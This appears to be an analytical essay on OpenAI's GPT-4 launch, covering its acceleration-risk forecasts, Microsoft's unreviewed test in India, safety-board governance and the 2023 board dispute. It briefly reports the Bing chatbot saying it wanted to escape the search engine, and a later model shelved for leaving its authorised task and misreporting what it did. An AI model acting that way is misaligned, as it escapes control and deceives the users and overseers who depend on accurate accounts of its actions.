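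A quieter launch also has a drawback for society. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on people and institutions noticing each new model so that they can adapt. A teacher who has not heard of GPT-4 will not redesign a homework assignment. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by publicizing the risks widely and the achievements less, for example by briefing schools and regulators and skipping the public demonstration. Journalists would still have written about the achievements, but with less material.

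### How OpenAI announced GPT-4

OpenAI publicized GPT-4's launch rather than keeping it quiet. In its blog post of 14 March 2023, quoted by Willison (2023), it called GPT-4 its "latest milestone" and claimed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests. It also said that GPT-4 was less capable than humans in many real situations and far from perfect. Brockman's tweet, reproduced by BOL News (2023), similarly described the model as still limited in many ways but able to pass the bar exam.

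The exam results were well suited to publicity because almost everyone understands what it means to do better than 90% of would-be lawyers, while few people outside the field know what a good score on a language-model benchmark is. OpenAI listed more than 30 scores in the technical report, including those for the SAT, high-school biology and the theory papers for three levels of sommelier. It also published the poor results. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 in either of the two high-school English exams, and ranked in the bottom 5% in the programming contest Codeforces.

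On the same afternoon, Brockman gave a 25-minute demonstration on YouTube. He had GPT-4 answer questions about part of the tax code and turn a photo of a rough website sketch in his notebook into a working page. Semafor's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* notes that OpenAI had not yet released the image feature to the public. The image demonstration is the launch's clearest example of publicity that could only add to acceleration in the short term, because it showed competitors what was possible before most users could benefit from it.

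OpenAI also named companies that were already building GPT-4 into their products. Fortune (2023) listed the payments company Stripe, the education nonprofit Khan Academy and the language app Duolingo. ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Official Launch of GPT-4 Multimodal Tech* added the bank Morgan Stanley. A launch with partners is hard to keep quiet, since each partner wants its own customers to know about it. Other companies in the same industries also learn that a competitor has adopted GPT-4 before them.

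The demonstration had 1.5 million views within 20 hours, and the announcement got four times as many likes on Twitter as ChatGPT's had, according to figures by the writer Shawn Wang that CodePen quotes. These numbers partly reflect how famous OpenAI had become, so they do not prove that its strategy was louder than in 2020. The way OpenAI released each model is better evidence that GPT-4's launch was louder than GPT-3's. For GPT-3, it released a paper without comment and then opened a private beta with a blog post and a few named users. For GPT-4, it released everything on one day, with a live show, exam scores that anyone could understand and a list of well-known partners, and sold access to the public through its $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

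Google announced AI features for Gmail and Google Docs earlier on the day GPT-4 launched, as Tom's Guide noted in its live coverage. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to promote GPT-4 heavily, because customers were comparing the two companies. It also illustrates why a company finds it hard to launch quietly while its competitors are seeking attention.

### Quiet publicity and technical secrecy

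OpenAI publicized GPT-4 much more than GPT-3, and the launch was quieter only in that the company told other researchers far less about the model. A company can decide how widely to publicize a model separately from how much to reveal to experts about building it. OpenAI announced GPT-3 with limited publicity but published a detailed paper that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data.

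In the technical report, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on both public and licensed data. It withheld the other details of the model's architecture and training, citing competition and safety. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

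OpenAI did publish one technical result that may have encouraged competitors. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models, using the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*.

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. OpenAI found the values of *a*, *b* and *c* from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI plotted the results with GPT-4's computing power set to 1, which hides the real amount. But the results could still be valuable to a rival's investors, because a very expensive training run is much less risky if developers can use cheap ones to predict how well it will go.

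The argument for secrecy is that it slows rivals, who have to discover for themselves which methods work and which fail. In a forum discussion after the launch, one commenter argued that outsiders could guess GPT-4's general design from the report and its list of contributors, but that a guess is a poor basis for spending a billion dollars. Publishing exact formulas and negative results might have let another competitor start months or years earlier. Other commenters expected most of the details to leak within about three months, for instance when employees changed jobs. If they were right, secrecy delayed rivals only briefly, though even a short delay may be worth having when users lose nothing by it.

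Some people worried about AI risk welcomed the secrecy for this reason. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's past openness had been wrong. In *AI #4*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave OpenAI great credit for admitting the mistake and thought the original plan to share everything had been terrible.

Critics thought OpenAI was protecting its business. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who wrote that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI". Secrecy also makes independent research harder. For example, outsiders who don't know what is in the training data can't properly check whether GPT-4 had already seen the exam questions. OpenAI ran its own check and reported the lower score wherever removing questions the model had seen made a difference, but readers can't verify that check.

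OpenAI's defenders can point out that the idea of sharing less is older than the company's commercial success. In a 2016 email, three years before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. Fortune (2024) reported the email after OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so they may not be representative, but this one shows that OpenAI didn't invent the idea to excuse its secrecy about GPT-4.

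OpenAI probably withheld details about GPT-4 both because it feared a race and because it feared losing customers. The secrecy doesn't show which motive mattered more, since either would have led the company to hide the same things. The two motives would have led to different choices only about publicity. A company that cared solely about acceleration would have launched quietly as well as keeping its methods secret. OpenAI publicized the launch heavily, which is also what a company would do if it wanted to sell as much as possible without helping its competitors.

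## How far OpenAI acted on the forecasts

OpenAI took neither of the measures that its forecasters expected to reduce acceleration. It launched GPT-4 without waiting a further six months, and it publicized the model more heavily than it had GPT-3. OpenAI may still have taken the forecasts seriously and decided that the drawbacks of acting on them outweighed the benefits.

### Three ways to follow a forecast

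The forecasters made predictions and, as far as outsiders know, no recommendations. Following them could mean any of these:

- a match, where the company does what the forecasters expected to reduce acceleration
- influence, where the company decides something differently because of the forecasts
- an explanation, where the company does something else and publishes its reasons

A match between the launch and the forecast is the easiest thing to check, but it can happen by accident. If a chip shortage had forced OpenAI to postpone GPT-4 until September, the launch would have matched the forecast even if nobody in charge had read it.

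The exercise would have been worth doing if the forecasts influenced OpenAI's launch decision. That depends on what OpenAI would have done without them, so outsiders could confirm it only from internal records, such as a plan with an earlier launch date and a message explaining why the date moved. The forecasts could also have influenced OpenAI without its actions matching the advice. If OpenAI had meant to launch in January and the forecasts persuaded it to wait until March, they had an effect, though a much smaller one than a six-month delay.

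A company could reject every forecast it commissioned and still meet this standard, as long as it explained its decision with reasons specific enough for readers to judge.

The public evidence supports these answers for the three launch features that OpenAI named:

| Feature | Match | Influence of the forecasts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No | Unknown | None for rejecting a further delay |
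| Publicity | No | Unknown | Partial |
| Commercialisation | No published forecast to compare | Unknown | None that mentions acceleration |

### Timing

OpenAI wrote in the system card that concern about acceleration was one reason it had spent six months (eight, in the card's first version) on safety work before the launch. It did not say that the forecasts were a reason, and it brought them up only in the next sentence.

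The forecasts could still have helped OpenAI decide on those six months if it commissioned them early enough. If they arrived in February 2023, the launch date was probably largely settled. OpenAI has not disclosed when it received them, so either is possible.

OpenAI gave no reason for rejecting a further delay. The closest the card comes is a general statement about balancing the launch's risks and benefits, which would fit almost any launch date. OpenAI could have explained briefly that the predicted benefit of a delay was small, that it expected a competitor to release a similar model by summer, or that six more months without public use would have taught it too little.

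Later statements did not explain why OpenAI decided against waiting longer to release GPT-4. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months on evaluations, outside red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities before the release.

At the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, witnesses described how OpenAI handled safety reviews. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, quoting Business Insider, reports that former board member Tasha McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later model announced in November 2023, needed an internal safety review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. In press reports of their testimony,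 neither McCauley nor Murati discussed the forecasts or the choice to launch GPT-4 in March.

The jury found for OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle what happened in the safety reviews.

### Publicity

OpenAI came closer to explaining the publicity. It wrote that quiet communications can have limited effect when a product gives people easy access to something new. But even a small reduction in acceleration would make a quiet launch worthwhile if it had no downside. OpenAI didn't name the downside its argument needed, such as losing customers or the chance to warn schools and regulators.

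The forecasts may have influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's size and training method. A forecaster could well have predicted that publishing these details would help rivals. But OpenAI's examples of the features the forecasters considered do not include technical disclosure, so this is only a guess.

### Commercialisation

OpenAI asked the forecasters about methods of commercialisation but published no predictions on the subject, so outsiders can't check whether the release matched them. It released GPT-4 in stages. In March 2023, ChatGPT subscribers got the model with a cap on messages, and developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI opened the model to all its existing paying developers in July. It also held back the image feature demonstrated at the launch.

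The staged release of GPT-4 is poor evidence that the forecasters influenced OpenAI. It is consistent with a concern about acceleration, since a slower roll-out means fewer products built on GPT-4 in the first months. But OpenAI explained the usage cap by saying that it expected to be severely short of computing capacity, and a shortage would have been reason enough to ration access.

### Who used GPT-4 before March 2023

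Expert testers had been using GPT-4 for months before 14 March 2023, the date treated above as the day it left OpenAI. Microsoft received the model at about the same time as the testers. In an account of how it built the new Bing, Microsoft wrote that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model the previous summer and that seeing it had inspired the project. The companies that announced GPT-4 products on launch day also had early access, and OpenAI reported in the system card what they had told it about building with the model.

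Some members of the public in India seem to have been using GPT-4 through a search engine before the end of 2022. People who use a search engine don't sign confidentiality agreements, as testers and business partners can.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft described the board in its October 2023 response to the British government's request for companies' AI safety policies. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include putting an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product. Each review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

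The board's stated focus was safety and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that the board also considered how a release would affect competitors, so it might not have looked at the acceleration forecasts even if it had worked perfectly.

### The test in India

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its passage on India in *OpenAI #16*. According to the passage, an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had given users there "an early version of ChatGPT" before finishing a mandatory safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that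 it "just was kind of completely ignored".

An earlier book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had reported much the same. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from it. In Hagey's account, Altman failed to tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Hagey also writes that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

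It is less clear what other people at OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report on the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The article also states that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. Both claims can be true only if the advice came from lower down in the company. Hagey and The New Yorker make the narrower claim that Altman did not tell the board.

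Kokotajlo, one of the four employees OpenAI credited with acceleration forecasting, had already spoken to The New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the test did not involve GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, Madhyamam reports.

### Which model Microsoft tested

The accounts differ on the model partly because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for years. In February 2023, after people found old complaints about the Bing chatbot, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports a similar statement, in which Microsoft added that "Sydney", the name the chatbot used for itself, was an old code name for that feature.

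GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the tests in 2020 and 2021 cannot have used the finished model. However, Microsoft could easily have switched the feature to a newer model later. If so, its 2023 statements were accurate about the feature's origins but left out the newer model.

The complaints are evidence of a test in late 2022, but they don't show which model was tested. Digital Trends describes a complaint about rude responses from "Sidney" that was posted on Microsoft's support site on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Digital Trends also reports that the tests took place in India and Indonesia between November and January.

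The New Yorker's phrase "an early version of ChatGPT" very probably refers to an early version of GPT-4, though it would normally suggest GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, reads it as GPT-4, Hagey names GPT-4, and Microsoft has confirmed it. There is no public figure for how many people used it or for how long.

### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, one day after Google announced its chatbot, Bard, as Verdict notes. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move slowly, because it could take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

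The strange answers soon appeared. In a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him, as Fortune (2023) recounts. Only a limited group could use the new Bing at that point, but the conversation made the newspaper's front page. Microsoft then limited chats to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

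Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended public testing, telling Axios that a company can't build the perfect product in a lab and has to "get it out and test it with people" (quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). OpenAI made a similar case for iterative deployment. But if the Journal's report is right, the two companies disagreed about when GPT-4 was ready for public testing.

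### A launch with several dates

GPT-4 became public in steps, and each revealed something different:

| Date | Who could use the model | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2022 | Expert testers and Microsoft, later also launch partners | Only what leaked |
| Late 2022 | Some Bing users in India | Very little, since almost nobody noticed |
| 7 February 2023 | People admitted to the new Bing | What a stronger model could do in a search engine, but not its name |
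| 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers and some developers | Its name, test scores and price |
| July 2023 | All existing paying developers | How it performed in many more products |

A forecaster asked about a further six months' delay would need to know which releases it covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping GPT-4 from the public entirely until September would lower the chance of a rival release by 10 percentage points. If the Bing preview alone has 60% of the full launch's effect on rivals, delaying only OpenAI's own launch would lower the chance by 4 points. Forecasters who didn't know about Microsoft's plans would have given the 10-point figure, and OpenAI would have been right to discount it.

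Microsoft's test in India was so obscure that it can hardly have made competitors hurry. But OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk covers falling safety standards and bad norms as well as speed, and testing a new model on the public before the agreed review was a clear lapse in standards. Nothing published shows that Microsoft did it out of fear of a rival. The forecasters' two measures, a later launch and less publicity, would not have prevented the lapse, because neither would make a partner wait for a review.

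OpenAI also may not have been able to delay GPT-4 on its own. Microsoft went ahead in India without the board's approval and with Bing despite OpenAI's warning. The terms of the companies' agreement are not public on whether OpenAI could have stopped it. If OpenAI could not, it could have postponed only its own sales. If it could have but chose not to, its decision not to wait dates from well before March.

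Microsoft's influence on how OpenAI could respond to a race went back further. According to the New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations over Microsoft's first investment. The first was to keep the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival that was close to AGI. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, and concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Mowshowitz stresses that Altman claims not to remember this, and Amodei now runs a competitor. If the account is accurate, section 2.12 of the system card quotes a promise that OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's permission to keep.

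### What became of the exercise

OpenAI has not published the better estimates of acceleration that it promised in 2023. Its later system cards for GPT-4o (2024), o1 (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) have no section on acceleration and do not mention hired forecasters. The GPT-4o card mentions faster scientific progress as a possible effect of such models, which is different from making competitors hurry.

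One reason for the change may be that OpenAI reorganised its risk assessments around what a model can do. In December 2023 it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI still promised in the framework to forecast how risks would develop, so that it could prepare safeguards in time, but these forecasts were about the abilities of its own models.

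The framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 has three main risk categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the closest to acceleration risk because it covers models that speed up AI research, which is one way timelines can shorten. The framework has no category for the risk that a launch would lead Google to cut its testing. Staff can't test for that by giving a model research tasks, as they can for self-improvement.

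OpenAI may still commission such forecasts privately. The 2023 exercise was not public until OpenAI chose to write a few sentences about it.

### The clause on competitors' safeguards

The 2025 framework requires strong safeguards for a model with "High" capability in one of the three categories, roughly one that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Competitors have a different role in this framework, because OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a "High" capability model without comparable safeguards.

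To do so, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other release has happened. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said it set this last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

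The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. Someone OpenAI refuses can then go to the rival. OpenAI's stricter safeguards now prevent less harm than before, but they still hinder biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions. Under the clause, OpenAI could relax its safeguards to stop, say, 70% of dangerous requests if it met the other conditions.

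In section 2.12, OpenAI asked how rivals would respond to its own release. The 2025 clause covers how OpenAI may respond to a rival's release, but does not require it to ask whether its own launches helped bring that release about.

This matters when the two effects form a loop. OpenAI launches a model, a competitor rushes out a rival model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI then has grounds to relax its own. The competitor may then feel less pressure to improve. Each step could be reasonable for the company that takes it, yet the result is the decline in safety standards that OpenAI warned about in 2023. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall, but doesn't limit how far the rival's can. To break the loop earlier, a company would have to estimate a model's effect on competitors before releasing it, as OpenAI tried to do for GPT-4.

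OpenAI has since changed the timing and terms of other launches, for different reasons. In June 2026 it faced a delay to GPT-5.6 because the White House wanted safety checks. Altman told staff that during the preview the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly cited competitors' likely reaction as a reason to delay any model since GPT-4.

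## What critics said and how OpenAI's choice can be defended

### A warning followed by a launch

In March 2023, readers of the system card noticed that OpenAI had warned about a race and then released GPT-4. One of them posted section 2.12 on an online forum with a short analysis. The poster wrote that OpenAI understood arms races, said it disliked them "for all the right reasons", and had decided against quiet publicity because that had not worked for ChatGPT. The poster put a row of question marks where OpenAI's reason for rejecting a further delay should have been, and concluded that there was an obvious gap between OpenAI's stated concerns and its actions.

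Someone replied that the text doesn't show whether OpenAI delayed GPT-4 because of the forecasts, or for how long. The poster then noticed that OpenAI had been testing the model since August and offered to edit the post to be fairer. They also explained that the question marks meant only that OpenAI had given no reason. They guessed that after eight months of waiting (the figure in the card's first version), another six would have achieved little.

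OpenAI contradicted itself only if it thought that reducing acceleration mattered more than everything it would lose by waiting, and it never wrote that. A hospital can publish an operation's death rate and still perform the operation, because some patients would be worse off without it. But the hospital should be able to say why the operation is worth the risk. OpenAI did not say why its launch date was worth the risk, and that is a better criticism than saying it contradicted itself.

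The poster's guess about OpenAI's reason is plausible for safety testing, where the first months usually uncover the worst problems, but less so for acceleration. If a launch makes rivals hurry, each month of delay holds them back about as much as the month before. The benefit shrinks only when something else, such as a competitor's release, makes rivals hurry.

Another forum commenter made the broader charge that OpenAI was the main force behind the race, because it was slightly ahead and pushing hardest to turn its models into products. They quoted OpenAI's promise from the previous month to change its plans if the harms of frequent release began to outweigh the benefits, and thought that this point had already passed. OpenAI had not specified how anyone would recognise that point, so the commenter could not show that it had broken its promise, and OpenAI could hardly have shown that it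 was keeping it.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more sarcastic. In his newsletter, he retold section 2.12 as an imaginary conversation. The forecasters confirm that GPT-4 will speed up rivals and suggest a quiet announcement, then a delay, and OpenAI turns down both. The joke makes the forecasts sound firmer than they were. OpenAI reported which changes would reduce acceleration, but not how much acceleration the forecasters expected from the launch it had planned. OpenAI also wrote that quiet communications can have limited effect, whereas Mowshowitz has it reply that they don't work.

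Mowshowitz was nevertheless glad that OpenAI had asked the question and consulted forecasters. He thought the safety work on GPT-4 would be entirely inadequate for a truly dangerous model, but was useful as a first serious rehearsal for one. This is a fair defence of a crude first attempt, but it depends on OpenAI repeating and improving the exercise. Its later system cards give no sign that it did.

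He also argued, about the card as a whole, that a company studies a product's risks when the benefits might justify them, because it would cancel the product if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. On this view, asking forecasters how a launch might do harm and then going ahead wouldn't be odd.

### The system card as a signal

In October 2023, seven months after the launch, criticism came from Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board. She was also a director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI.

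A careless company has as much reason as a careful one to say it is careful, so rivals learn little from such statements. Political scientists have long studied the same problem between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that when nobody can send a credible signal, the result can be as bad as war. One solution is a costly signal, which CSET defines as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its word.

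Imbrie and colleagues describe four kinds of cost. The examples here apply them to a company in OpenAI's position:

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promising not to release its next model before a set date |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building a large facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Giving up sales for every month it holds a model back |
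| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them | Making a model easier to interpret, which customers may also value |

Imbrie and colleagues wrote that the GPT-4 system card had been well received by researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks, but seemed to have been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They thought this was mainly because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier without such detailed safety testing. They presumed that OpenAI had seen no need for such testing because customers were already using GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's success then led competitors to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Imbrie and colleagues thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

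They contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. They classed the decision as an installment cost and wrote that it showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a delay says more about a company than a document does. Suppose outsiders think it equally likely that OpenAI is careful or careless. A careful company publishes a long system card 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time, since a card is fairly cheap and makes good publicity. Seeing the card raises the probability that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 60%:

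0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of holding back a finished model for six months, and a careless one only a 2% chance. A delay would raise the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 94%. Launching without a delay would lower it only to 42%, because most careful companies would launch too. Outsiders who see both a system card and a prompt launch would put it at 52%, close to where they started. This fits the paper's view that OpenAI had sent a muddled message. It also means that critics can't infer much about OpenAI's sincerity from the launch alone.

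OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular and never meant it as a message to anyone. Imbrie and colleagues accept this, and treat ChatGPT as an example of how actions not designed to reveal intentions can overshadow deliberate signals. This defense is weaker for GPT-4, because by March 2023 OpenAI knew how a popular launch could affect its rivals, and it publicized GPT-4 much more heavily than it had ChatGPT.

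A delay also can't fully work both as a signal and as a way to slow rivals down. To send the signal, OpenAI would have had to reveal that it was holding back a much better model, which could have made rivals hurry. Anthropic's restraint with Claude could likewise reassure only people who knew that Claude existed. CSET recognises the general difficulty and advises leaders to consider whether, how and to whom to reveal a capability. OpenAI could have told a few rival executives or government officials in private, though they might have leaked the news, or the rivals might have hurried anyway.

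### Altman's objection and the board dispute

Altman thought the paper had harmed OpenAI. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times in November 2023 that he met Toner to discuss it and then described the meeting in an email to colleagues. He complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those developing AI.

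The investigation had little to do with the paper's subject. Metz and colleagues say it concerned the data OpenAI used to build its technology, while Futurism says it concerned a leak of users' personal information. Altman's more general point is reasonable, because a regulator or journalist could quote a director's criticism as an admission by the company.

Sutskever, who was then also on the board, disliked the paper too. He testified in October 2025 that he had found it a strange thing for Toner to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and had supported the idea at least once. He remembered that the paper praised Anthropic but could not recall what it criticised about OpenAI.

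Soon afterwards, on 17 November 2023, Sutskever joined Toner and two other directors in firing Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Toner left the board.

The paper mattered to the dispute mainly because of how Altman allegedly responded to it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, citing a report in The New Yorker, says that he played directors off against one another to force Toner out. Toner made a similar accusation the following year, saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, as quoted in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). During the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting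 some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023).

Some observers thought the paper was only a pretext. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. This is speculation about Altman's motives, although the directors had been unable to agree on how to fill vacant seats.

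Toner has denied that the board fired Altman for racing, writing after she stepped down that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023). At the 2026 trial, she testified that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than on any one event, according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when the quarrel over the paper began.

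The dispute is therefore evidence of how hard it was for anyone with authority at OpenAI to publicly criticise its part in the race, but we can learn little from it about whether the board thought OpenAI had launched GPT-4 too early. Most companies would be unhappy if a director published a paper that compared them unfavourably with a competitor. But OpenAI had told its investors that its directors' duty was to humanity, and a director with that duty may have good reason to discuss such a comparison publicly.

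### A company judging its own effect on the race

The launch of GPT-4 could affect competitors, governments and people who never used it, but OpenAI alone decided whether the risk was acceptable. It also stood to earn money from the launch. Even if its judgement was good, nobody outside the company could confirm that without seeing the forecasts.

Jack Clark, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Anthropic, described the wider problem in the week of the launch. In issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he called GPT-4 more interesting as a political artifact than as a technical one. He saw it as a powerful tool that would affect the economy and society, controlled by "a single private sector actor" that set the terms on which everyone else could use it. He compared it to a large oil refinery at the start of the oil age. The power of the early oil companies eventually provoked a political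 reaction, including antitrust law, and Clark expected something similar to happen with AI.

Clark also pointed out that even OpenAI and its partners did not know everything the model could do, because users would discover many of its abilities only over the following months and years. This makes the forecasters' task look harder too, since they had to predict how rivals would react to a product before anyone had found its best uses.

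Governments were in a poor position to check OpenAI's work. In the same issue, Clark discussed an essay by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister. Phillips estimated that one private laboratory in California was training a single model with at least 25 times the computing power that the entire British state had for research.

Clark did not discuss the acceleration forecasts, and his company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI. But Anthropic also decides for itself when to release its models, so his argument applies equally to it and is hard to dismiss as an attack on a rival.

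OpenAI had no outside standard to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared the company's safety work with the voluntary risk framework published by NIST, the American standards agency, in January 2023. NIST advised developers to weigh the consequences of failure regularly when deciding whether to release a system, but it did not define how often that was or which consequences were too severe, so companies could mostly decide for themselves. The article quotes a proposal for a much stricter rule that would require developers to prove a system will do no harm before releasing it. No developer could prove this about acceleration, because none can show in advance how every rival will behave.

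OpenAI had an internal check, its nonprofit board, but the board was not well informed. Toner told an interviewer that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Hetzner. Robertson and colleagues report that Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified in 2026 that the whole board had been extremely concerned at not hearing about the launch beforehand. In OpenAI's defence, it had expected ChatGPT to be a minor release, and a board doesn't need to approve all of those. But if OpenAI could not tell which of its launches would start a race, the board needed to hear about more of them.

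Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article for The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were hardly neutral, having already lost a fight for control of OpenAI, but they had also seen its governance from the inside.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding the numbers. A forecast that Google had a 70% chance of matching GPT-4 by a certain date might have attracted investors to Google, and some forecasts may have relied on confidential information. Journalists could also have treated an experimental estimate as a firm prediction. But OpenAI could still have published the number of forecasters, the kinds of indicators they used, and whether they expected a large or a small effect from waiting, and it could have shown the full results to an outside reviewer.

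A better safeguard would have been for OpenAI to decide in advance what result would change its plan. For example, it could have told its board before the exercise that it would wait if the median forecast showed that a delay would lower the chance of a worrying event by at least 10 percentage points. OpenAI could have chosen a high threshold, but it could not have raised that threshold after seeing the forecasts. In CSET's terms, this would have tied OpenAI's hands, and announcing the threshold publicly would have tied them much more.

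### Voluntary disclosure

OpenAI's first defence is that critics know about the forecasts only because it chose to disclose them. No law required it to hire forecasters or to report a prediction that made its launch look worse. Few people would have noticed if it had left out section 2.12.

Later events support the claim that such openness was voluntary. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one. Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and one governance expert called it "meager". Fortune (2025) reported both cases while discussing whether openness can backfire. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had behaved alarmingly in tests, and the bad publicity might persuade other companies to disclose less.

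The same could happen with acceleration forecasts. If a company that publishes an awkward forecast gets more criticism than one that never asks for a forecast, companies will learn not to ask. That gives critics some reason to be gentler with OpenAI, and the Federation of American Scientists recommended that other laboratories follow OpenAI's example in outlining their safety practices.

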